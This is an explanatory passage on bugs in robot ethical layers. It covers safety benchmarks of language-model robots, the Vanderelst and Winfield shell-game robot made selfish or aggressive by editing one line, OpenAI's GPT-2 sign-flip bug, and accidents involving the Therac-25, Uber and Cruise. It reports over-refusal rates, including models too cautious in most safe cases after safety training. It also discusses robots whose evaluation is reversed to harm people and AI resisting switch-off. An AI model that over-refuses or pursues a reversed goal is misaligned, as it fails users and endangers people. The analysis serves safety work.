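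Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it only after the area was clear. They also claim large gains over the previous model in following safety instructions, though both results come from the company's own tests. A robot must also time its response to a danger correctly. When the model had to find the moment in a video when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was wrong by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough that a robot with a sound rule against spilling hot drinks could still scald someone.

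Google DeepMind's terms are more cautious than its announcements. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's limits, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work in areas including healthcare and transport, which rules out running a hospital care robot or a driverless car with it.

The document also gives a limit of about 128,000 tokens per request. Tokens are the small pieces of text and images that such models process. The 128-rule constitution that scored best in 2025 has about 298,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, it would take up more than half of the limit before the robot added any pictures or conversation. Code that shortens long requests to fit could delete some of the rules without causing an error message. Builders can guard against this by having the software check that the whole constitution is present before each decision.

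### Independent tests of language-model robots

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. Some tasks show a single image and others a sequence of images from a robot's work. The model can go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To be marked fully correct, the model must choose the right response, identify any danger and propose an action that would work. Another model did most of the marking and agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample of answers.

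Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on single images. The table shows them with two other models, one of which Cui and colleagues also trained on 40,000 safety examples.

| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Too cautious, sequences | Accepted a harmful task, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
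| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 47.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 71.9% | 0.0% |

The strongest models almost never accepted a harmful task, but they were often too cautious, meaning that they did something other than go ahead with a safe task. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a smaller model made for robots, was not cautious enough. Safety training stopped Qwen3.5-4B from accepting any harmful task in the sequences, but made it too cautious in nearly three-quarters of the safe cases. A hospital that used such a robot would face constant interruptions, and its staff might start to approve the robot's requests without reading them.

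Ambiguous questions do not explain the low scores. When three more experts chose a response for a sample of the single images, their majority answer matched the official one 94.0% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the official response for 72.6% of the images.

Recognising the danger did not always lead to a safe action either. In the sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra's plan was inadequate in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the right danger. Builders who test only whether a model can spot hazards would miss these failures. A robot can also take a precaution too late. If it puts an apple on a dirty plate and then cleans the plate, everything may look safe at the end. *IS-Bench* (2025) therefore checks whether a robot has dealt with a danger before it takes the step that the danger affects. Leading models of early 2025 had difficulty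 getting this order right.

Cui and colleagues used generated videos, and the models only had to describe what they would do. *LEASH* (2026) examines models that plan and act as robot controllers. The six it tested had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%, so the choice of model greatly affects safety. It proposes a safety layer with three gates that use the same safety policy as the planner. The gates may catch a planner that ignores the policy, but if the policy contains a mistake, all three could let the same harmful action through.

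Cui and colleagues' test covers physical dangers, unclear instructions and harmful requests, so a robot could score well even if it served patients of one race more slowly than others. To detect discrimination, testers would need to repeat the same scene with different people and compare the robot's choices. Tests with the people who will live or work with the robot are also lacking. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports no known benchmark that measures, on real robots with real users over several sessions, whether a robot does what its users intend.

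### Comparing the four designs

Language models can handle a much wider range of situations than the other designs, but it is harder to find out why they made a particular choice. A model can cite a rule from its constitution, but reading the constitution cannot confirm that the model will apply the rule correctly next time. Where one error could cause serious injury, builders can let a language model propose actions and have a small rule-based governor enforce the few limits that must never be broken. The governor still needs accurate information, so it should not get all its facts from the model it is checking.

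| Design | How easily people can inspect it | New situations | Typical bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | The scores and the rule are readable, but the simulator may be complex | Good if the simulator predicts correctly and a suitable action is on the list | A wrong prediction or score makes a harmful action look best |
| Rule-based governor | Very easily, because each refusal names a rule | Poor outside the cases its designers foresaw | A missing fact or a reversed condition permits a forbidden action |
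| Learned principle | The rule is short, but people must also check the cases and scores behind it | Fair if the same duties are involved | One wrong label moves a threshold or removes a duty |
| Language model with a constitution | The rules are readable, but the way the model applies them is not | Broad but unreliable | The model applies a sensible rule to the wrong object, or sees the danger and proposes an inadequate action |

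## How one wrong line can reverse or disable the ethics

The code that judges results is often the shortest part of an ethical layer. A robot may need thousands of lines to locate people, predict their movements and simulate its own options, but its evaluation function can be a single formula. An error in that formula leaves the robot's other abilities intact, but the robot may use them against the person it is supposed to help, or not use them at all. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the change can be by editing one line of a working robot's program.

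### A robot that helps someone win a shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles the cups and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a woman who plays with the help of a robot called Walter. Walter can see through the cups and stops her whenever she is about to choose the wrong one.

They staged a simple version with two Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, a red one playing the woman and a blue one playing Walter. Two marked places on the floor, which they called buttons, stood in for the cups. Moving onto the correct button earned a reward, and moving onto the wrong one brought a penalty. The woman chose without knowing which button was correct. Walter received the answer at the start of each trial, and overhead cameras supplied both robots' positions, so the experiment did not test whether Walter could work out either for itself.

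Walter's ethical layer ran about once a second and compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left button, walking to the right one, pointing to the left one and pointing to the right one. It predicted where each action would leave both robots, as follows:

1. It compared the woman's direction of movement with the direction of each button, and took the closer match as her goal.
2. It extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both avoided obstacles. Otherwise it predicted that each would reach its goal.
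3. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the woman would believe Walter and go to the button it pointed to.

The layer then scored each predicted position with the same curve that Vanderelst and Winfield had used in their earlier design:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and, if the buttons are 2 metres apart, almost exactly 1 at the correct one.

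The table gives the scores when the woman is heading for the wrong button, assuming the buttons are 2 metres apart, Walter starts 1.5 metres from the wrong one, and Walter could reach it before her.

| Walter's action | Predicted result for the woman | Her score | Walter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | She presses the wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the correct button | She presses the wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 |
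| Walk to the wrong button | Walter blocks her, and she stops half a metre away | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | She turns and presses the correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | She presses the wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The layer overrides whatever Walter is doing if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. The helpful version of Walter uses only the woman's scores. Her best and worst scores differ by 0.92, so Walter waves its arms towards the correct button, which has the highest score.

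If she is already heading for the correct button, several actions tie at about 1, and the published rule does not specify which one Walter should take. Walter did nothing in the experiment, so the program presumably favoured doing nothing in a tie.

### Three versions of one line

The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed decides whose score counts. With clearer names for the variables, the three versions are:

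```
q = q_woman      # helpful
q = q_walter     # selfish
q = -q_woman     # aggressive
```

The rest of the program stayed the same. The selfish Walter always went to the correct button to collect the reward. It blocked the woman if she was going there too, and let her lose if she was going to the wrong button.

The aggressive Walter did nothing when she was heading for the wrong button. When she was heading for the correct one, it pointed to the other, and she switched and lost. Because of the minus sign, letting her win by doing nothing scored −1.00, while misleading her scored −0.08, the highest value on the list. This Walter never went to the correct button itself, because its own reward no longer counted.

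A reversed robot can do more harm than one that acts at random. When the woman is heading for the correct button, only one of the five actions makes her lose, so a robot choosing at random would make her lose about one time in five. The aggressive Walter searches for that action and finds it every time. More options and better predictions would make the helpful version more helpful and the reversed version more dangerous.

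The selfish Walter's behaviour depends on a small difference between two scores. The formula measures distance from the wrong button, not closeness to the reward. Under the table's assumptions, standing still scores 0.999996 and walking to the correct button scores just over 0.9999999. If a programmer rounded the scores to two decimal places, the two actions would tie and Walter might stay where it was.

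### How the same change could happen by accident

Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line deliberately. They worried most that manufacturers or hackers might do the same, which led Winfield to doubt whether explicitly ethical robots were a good idea. But a programmer could also type the wrong version by mistake, and the computer would run it without reporting an error.

One ordinary way to make the mistake is to copy scores between robots that score results in opposite directions. The 2014 robot that guarded the hole scored danger from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), while Walter's formula scores safety, so the highest number is best. A programmer who copied the danger scores into Walter's program would make it choose the most dangerous result.

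Many standard optimization programs look for the lowest value, so programmers often put a minus sign in front of a score they want to be high. If a colleague later switches to a program that looks for the highest value and leaves the minus sign in place, the robot will rank its options in reverse. Each programmer's work is reasonable on its own, and the error appears only when the two pieces of code run together.

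A vague comment can have the same effect. If it describes *d* as "distance from the button", someone may measure *d* from the correct button. The correct button then scores 0.08 and the wrong one scores 1.

### Five errors followed through

The errors below are illustrations. Nobody has reported them in a real ethical robot, but their effects follow from the published formula and threshold. Here is a simplified version of the code:

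```
1  d = distance(woman, wrong_button)      # in metres
2  q = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 * (d - 0.25)))
3  if best_q - worst_q > 0.2:
4      do(best_action)
```

*A wrong sign.* An extra minus sign in front of the whole formula in line 2 produces the aggressive Walter. Leaving out the minus sign before the 10 also reverses the ethics, because the wrong button then scores 0.92 and the correct one almost 0. In both cases the robot works against the woman. If the programmer instead types a plus sign for the minus sign inside the brackets, the wrong button scores 0.92 and the correct one 1.00. The difference of 0.08 is below the threshold, so the layer never acts and the robot ignores her.

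If line 1 measures Walter's distance instead of the woman's, the layer protects Walter and disregards her, which reproduces the selfish robot. A tester who watched only Walter might approve, since Walter avoids the wrong button and goes to the correct one. The fault shows only when the tester also watches what happens to the woman.

Suppose the programmer misplaces a decimal point in line 3 and types 2.0 instead of 0.2. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so no two scores can differ by more than 1 and the layer can never act. It still predicts and scores actions correctly. A log of those scores would show pointing to the correct button as the best action, and an investigator might not realise that Walter had never done it.

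This error is also hard to detect by watching the robot, because doing nothing is the right behaviour whenever the woman chooses correctly. If she chooses at random, half of the trials look normal on average, and a demonstration with three trials has a one in eight chance of looking normal throughout.

Suppose the cameras report distances in centimetres and line 1 passes them on as if they were metres. If the woman is going to stop 10 cm from the centre of the wrong button, *d* should be 0.1, which gives a score of 0.18. The program uses 10 instead, which gives a score so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. Pointing to the correct button also scores 1, so the program has no basis for making Walter help.

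A test could easily miss this bug. When the woman's path is clear, the layer predicts that she will finish exactly on the button. Her distance from it is then zero in either centimetres or metres, so the score is correctly 0.08 and Walter helps as it should. The fault appears only when the predicted position is slightly off the button. The score should pass 0.5 at 25 cm from the wrong button, but in the faulty program it passes 0.5 at 0.25 cm.

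*A crash that lets actions through.* Programmers often tell a robot what to do if part of its software fails. For example:

```
try:
    action = ethical_layer(planned_action)
except:
    action = planned_action
```

If the ethical layer stops with an error, this code carries out the planned action unchecked. A programmer might write it this way to keep a minor fault from freezing the robot. But if someone walks between the camera and the woman, the program has no position for her, the distance calculation fails, and the robot proceeds without an ethical check. In a care home, people are likely to block the camera's view when they gather round someone who has fallen, which may be when the layer is most needed.

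Vanderelst and Winfield changed their position on a similar question. They considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server to protect them from hackers. In a 2016 draft of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a robot that failed the check would be disabled. In the 2018 version, a failed check disables only the ethics, and the robot carries on without them. That may be acceptable if the robot's ordinary controls are safe on their own, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that relies on its ethical layer to avoid hurting people.

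The table compares the errors. Vanderelst and Winfield observed the behaviour in the first three rows, and the rest is deduction.

| Version of the program | Woman heading for the wrong button | Woman heading for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Points to the correct button | Does nothing |
| Extra minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |
| Walter's score used for hers | Goes to the correct button and lets her lose | Goes to the correct button and blocks her |
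| Threshold of 2.0 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Centimetres read as metres | Does nothing, unless the prediction puts her exactly on the button | Does nothing |
| Crash lets actions through | Carries out its planned action | Carries out its planned action |

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

Programmers have made a sign error like this by accident, though in a language model rather than a robot. In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) explains the method and what went wrong.

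People read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second model, called the reward model, learned from their choices to give any continuation a score, *r*. The training program then adjusted GPT-2 to write text that scored higher.

If the score had been the only goal, GPT-2 would have drifted into incoherent text that happened to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the way the original GPT-2 wrote:

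reward = *r* − β*k*

Here *k* is the logarithm of the ratio of the adjusted model's probability of writing the text to the original model's. Text that the original would almost never have written can have a large *k*. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, called a KL penalty.

Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the whole reward and the penalty for unnatural text within it. The penalty was reversed twice and so still worked, but the score was reversed only once, giving −*r* − β*k*. Reversing only the whole reward would have given −*r* + β*k*, which usually produces gibberish because it turns the penalty into a bonus. GPT-2 instead learned to write what people disliked, in natural English.

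The effect is easier to see with numbers. The scores below are invented, with β set to 0.1.

| Continuation | *r* | *k* | Correct reward | Whole reward reversed | Reward and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 8 | −3.8 | 3.8 | **2.2** |
| Gibberish | −2 | 60 | −8.0 | **8.0** | −4.0 |

The highest number in each of the last three columns is in bold and marks the text the training would favour. A single reversal favours gibberish, which anyone would recognise as a fault, while the double reversal favours fluent text of the worst kind.

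The text was sexually explicit because of a rule meant to prevent such text. The team had told the people who compared continuations to treat explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned to give it very low scores, and the reversed training turned those into very high rewards. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the language model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

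The researchers were asleep during this and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the bug remarkable because "the result was not gibberish but maximally bad output". "Bad" here means bad by the standard of the team's instructions. The text was offensive but could not injure anyone, whereas a robot with the same fault might.

OpenAI suggested a remedy borrowed from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A similar control would let anyone rating the text halt the training. This would work only if the raters saw what the model was currently writing, and in some of OpenAI's experiments they rated only text from the original GPT-2.

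Continuing to collect ratings would not have fixed the problem either. The more people disliked a text, the lower the reward model would learn to score it, and the more strongly the reversed training would favour it. A robot that learns from its users' complaints could have the same fault, and each complaint would then make its behaviour worse.

### Whether ethical bugs are like other bugs

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that every ethical theory has bugs, but that this poses no special difficulty because any other set of instructions for a machine has them too. He says programmers should discover the bugs gradually and remove them as they update the software. He would start developing ethical programs now, so that they are ready before machines become much more intelligent than people, and add safeguards against malfunction, as for any machine.

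This approach works well when programmers can spot an error early and it does little damage. They would notice the aggressive Walter within its first few trials, and the damage would be a few lost bets. But when they discover a bug gradually, the evidence may be harm to someone, such as a patient injured by a care robot.

Hooker also relies partly on the machine's own ethics. He expects a truly ethical machine to agree to be switched off for repair, and not to reprogram itself to escape its ethics, because that would be unethical. A robot whose evaluation function has the wrong sign cannot be trusted to do either, so its builders need an off switch that does not depend on the ethical layer.

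Nallur is more worried. He calls the ethics of a robot like Vanderelst and Winfield's, which followed Asimov's laws, "extremely fragile", because a typing error that is still valid code could completely reverse its priorities. In his description, the program gives a negative number to any result that breaks a law, and the most negative number to a breach of the First Law, which protects people. If, for example, those numbers were −100, −10 and −1, and a programmer left out the first minus sign, the robot would still avoid disobeying orders and damaging itself, but it would score hurting a person at +100, higher than any other result.

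Nallur sees no alternative to careful, expensive experiments for checking that such a robot's ethics are right. He also points to Susan and Michael Anderson's method for finding some bugs before they can hurt anyone. They moved their ethical programs from software alone to simulated robots and then to real ones, so they could correct errors at each stage.

Hooker and Nallur agree that people can remove ethical bugs, but their arguments differ over how much harm a single bug can do first. The shell game supports Nallur, since one character was enough to turn a helper into an opponent. Ordinary robot software can be just as fragile, because a wrong sign in the steering code could send a car into a wall. But a reversed evaluation function uses the robot's predictions to find the most harmful action available, whereas a steering error would harm people only by chance.

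### Designing so that a reversal does less harm

Besides looking for errors, designers can arrange the system so that a small error cannot lead to the worst result. The article *hyperexistential separation*, on the AI research website the Alignment Forum, proposes this for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. The aim is to prevent outcomes worse than human extinction, such as an AI that keeps people alive to torment them.

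If engineers gave such an AI a complete and accurate description of everything people value, it would also contain a description of what people most want to avoid, and a single reversed sign would make that its goal. Computers usually store the sign of such a number as one bit, so even a hardware fault could reverse it. The article's example is a cosmic ray striking the machine.

One possible protection is a decoy. The engineers could tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a specific meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the world with these papers instead of tormenting people. The article rejects this version because an intelligent machine might realise that nobody would write the code if its own values did not mention it. It would then have a reason to delete the decoy from any successor it built. A decoy based on something that would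 occasionally happen anyway might last longer, if the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

The article's preferred approach is to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's values. The AI would avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. If people supplied examples of bad outcomes, they would give death and anything worse the same label. A reversed sign could still be disastrous, but the AI would have no description of the worst outcomes to aim for.

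The article reserves extra separation for the few outcomes so bad that even a tiny chance of them matters. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the mistake. Any machine powerful enough to do great good is also close to one that does great harm.

Designers of ordinary robots can use the same idea on a smaller scale. Walter's list of actions includes pointing to the wrong button, which is never the best way to help. Suppose the designers remove that action and the sign then flips. If the woman is heading for the correct button, none of the remaining four actions sends her to the wrong one, so all of them score about −1. Their scores differ by far less than 0.2, so the layer does not act. If she is heading for the wrong button, Walter still fails to help, but she is no worse off than she would be without a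 robot.

This protection doesn't make the helpful Walter any less useful, but it covers only some errors. If the program recorded the wrong button as the correct one, Walter would still mislead her. Dangerous actions are harder to remove from other robots, because their useful actions rely on the same abilities. A care robot that can lift patients could drop one, and a car that can swerve to avoid a pedestrian could also swerve into one.

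The usual reply to worries about reversal is that developers would notice such an obvious fault. If a system starts with no skills and trains on a reversed goal, it may fail to learn anything useful, or misbehave while still too limited to do much damage. A reversal is also most dangerous when the rest of the system works, because a robot that predicts people's behaviour poorly will be bad at deliberately harming them.

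This is a good argument about systems that learn their skills and their goal together, although OpenAI's team didn't notice the error until the training was over. It is weaker for robots with a separate ethical layer. Walter could already walk, point and predict the woman's movements before anyone loaded the evaluation function, so a wrong sign took full effect in the first trial. A faulty update could do the same to robots that had worked well for years.

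The reply also applies only to errors that people can see. In the imaginary fleet used earlier, 1,000 robots met 200 emergencies a year between them. If a reversed sign affected their ordinary decisions, somebody would probably notice on the first day. But if a threshold of 2.0 had disabled the layer, the average robot would work for five years before it met an emergency in which the fault mattered.

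## What software errors have done in machines in use

Walter's errors made a small robot lose a few bets, but software errors in machines that people use have injured and killed people. Investigators have described several cases in enough detail to show what the software did. These cases involved one radiation therapy machine and three self-driving cars.

The records of all four show how an error in timing, perception or requirements puts people in danger. An explicit ethical layer would be open to the same errors, because it needs correct facts about people and its decision has to reach the motors unchanged and in time. None of the four had such a layer, so their records cannot show how often one would fail or whether it would have chosen better.

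### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications.

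In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a metal cone evened out their intensity. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The designers intended the computer to set the beam and the turntable for the same mode, and to block the beam if they did not match. A beam of X-ray strength without the X-ray equipment in front of it would severely burn a patient.

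The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks that prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software written mostly by one programmer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

On 21 March 1986 a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for a dose of 180 rads, which is an ordinary amount for one session. This is what happened:

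1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved to the bottom of the screen. The software began setting the magnets for an X-ray beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. She saw her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within the eight seconds.
3. One part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to its electron position. Another part had already read the old letter and left the beam set for X-rays.
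4. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.
5. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused, and the beam fired again.

The man felt something like an electric shock from the first dose and was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The operator did not know, because neither the video monitor nor the intercom was working that day. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator corrected the same typing mistake while treating another patient, who died within three weeks.

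The program was supposed to detect such changes. Much simplified, the faulty part worked like this:

```
look_for_edits = True
for magnet in magnets:
    set(magnet)
    wait()                     # detects edits only if look_for_edits is True
    look_for_edits = False     # belongs after the loop
```

Because the last line is inside the loop, the program checked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet. AECL fixed this by moving the step to the end. It also had to fix a second error. The program recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, but not whether it was still there. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

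One software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, appeared only when the operator typed very fast, so slow, careful testing would never have exposed it. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine after the first accident in Tyler, Texas, and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until they could type fast enough to produce it at will. AECL reproduced it only after he explained that the typing had to be fast.

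The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. On 17 January 1987 a man was due to receive 86 rads. The operator had turned the turntable to a third position, which puts a mirror in the beam's path so that staff can aim with ordinary light. He then gave the command to move it back. The software was supposed to check the turntable before firing, and a counter told it whether the check was necessary:

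```
counter = (counter + 1) % 256          # one byte: 255 + 1 becomes 0
if counter != 0: check_turntable()
```

Any counter value except zero told the program to make the check. The program added one to the counter each time it ran its set-up routine, which it did several hundred times before a treatment. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give his command at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. After a second attempt, the patient had received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL repaired the program so that it set the counter to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

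Both causes were coding bugs, but Leveson and Turner put more weight on AECL's decision to rely on software for safety. The Therac-20 is good evidence for this. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, which triggered the same bug that killed two people in Tyler, Texas. In Chicago the bug only blew fuses, because the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

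False reassurance also delayed the discovery. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not show that the switch had failed. It changed the design and wrote to hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that letter. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Some of the causes will never be known because, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Her account with Turner draws on lawsuits and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration.

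The regulator eventually made AECL add hardware that could stop the beam independently of the software. But thirty years later, Leveson wrote in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

A robot with a governor could have the same race condition as the machine in Tyler. If the planner changes a plan after the governor has read it but before the motors start, the robot carries out an action the governor did not approve. Builders can avoid this by having the governor pass on the exact command it approved.

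### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

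Uber's engineers wanted the car to drive smoothly and not brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so when the software detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second. During that second, it could check the hazard or look for another path, and the employee could take over. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

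The table follows the software's view of the woman. She was walking steadily across the road from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
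| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and the one-second delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alarm sounded. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

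The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. If someone is three metres from the lane and then two metres from it, the two measurements together show that the person is approaching. The second alone shows only the person's position. After each change, the software therefore had no movement from which to predict the pedestrian's path. It also did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian might be heading across the road where there was no crossing. It could predict such a path only from the movement of someone it had classified as a pedestrian for long enough, and it never classified her as one.

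The car reported no faults during the trip, and the software did much of what its designers had specified. The cause was therefore a mixture of perception errors and wrong requirements. Uber knew enough to correct the requirements. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators met people crossing the road away from crossings. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this danger but left it out of the software.

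Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

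An earlier prediction would have helped much more. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Uber also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

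Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. As with the Therac-25, the builders had removed an independent protection without fully replacing it.

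The NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, including five of the last six seconds. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lack of oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. That ranking is open to question, because Uber had designed the car to depend on an attentive person, and the NTSB itself calls long lapses of attention a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one.

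An ethical layer might have made little difference in Tempe. A rule that prioritised pedestrians above everything else would not have applied, because the software had not recorded a pedestrian. Uber's software was also designed not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and an evaluation function could produce the same behaviour. If the function gives every collision the same score, hitting someone at 40 mph counts as no worse than hitting them at 10 mph, so slowing down before an unavoidable collision does not improve the score.

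### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco did its worst harm after a collision, whereas the car in Tempe had failed before the impact. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and was meant to respond to a collision either by making an emergency stop and staying there or by pulling over so that it did not block traffic.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both a woman in the road and a car with a human driver in the next lane. The events then followed in this order:

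1. The other car, about one car length ahead, hit the woman and threw her in front of the taxi.
2. The taxi's sensors registered that impact, and the taxi slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her too.
3. The software classified the second collision as an impact on the taxi's side.
4. It therefore chose to pull over, and dragged the woman 20 feet, or about six metres.

A GM Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that followed: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's own position.

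The immediate cause was a perception error, in which the software recorded the wrong type of collision. The requirement was also weak because it let that one classification decide whether the taxi would move, even though moving by mistake can kill someone, while staying still by mistake blocks a lane. The software had been tracking a person beside the taxi but lost track of her after the impact. A rule against moving until it had located her would have kept the taxi still despite the misclassification.

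Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect: the taxi might pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", for example after hitting someone "positioned low on the ground".

By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, the department did so on 24 October partly because it said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the incident. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

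Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. A detailed analysis of the crash by the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) takes most of its references from a report by Cruise's lawyers and a redacted version of Exponent's findings. The account is probably reliable on the main errors, since it reflects badly on the company, but an independent engineer could not check it against the code.

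### Waymo and the school buses, from 2025

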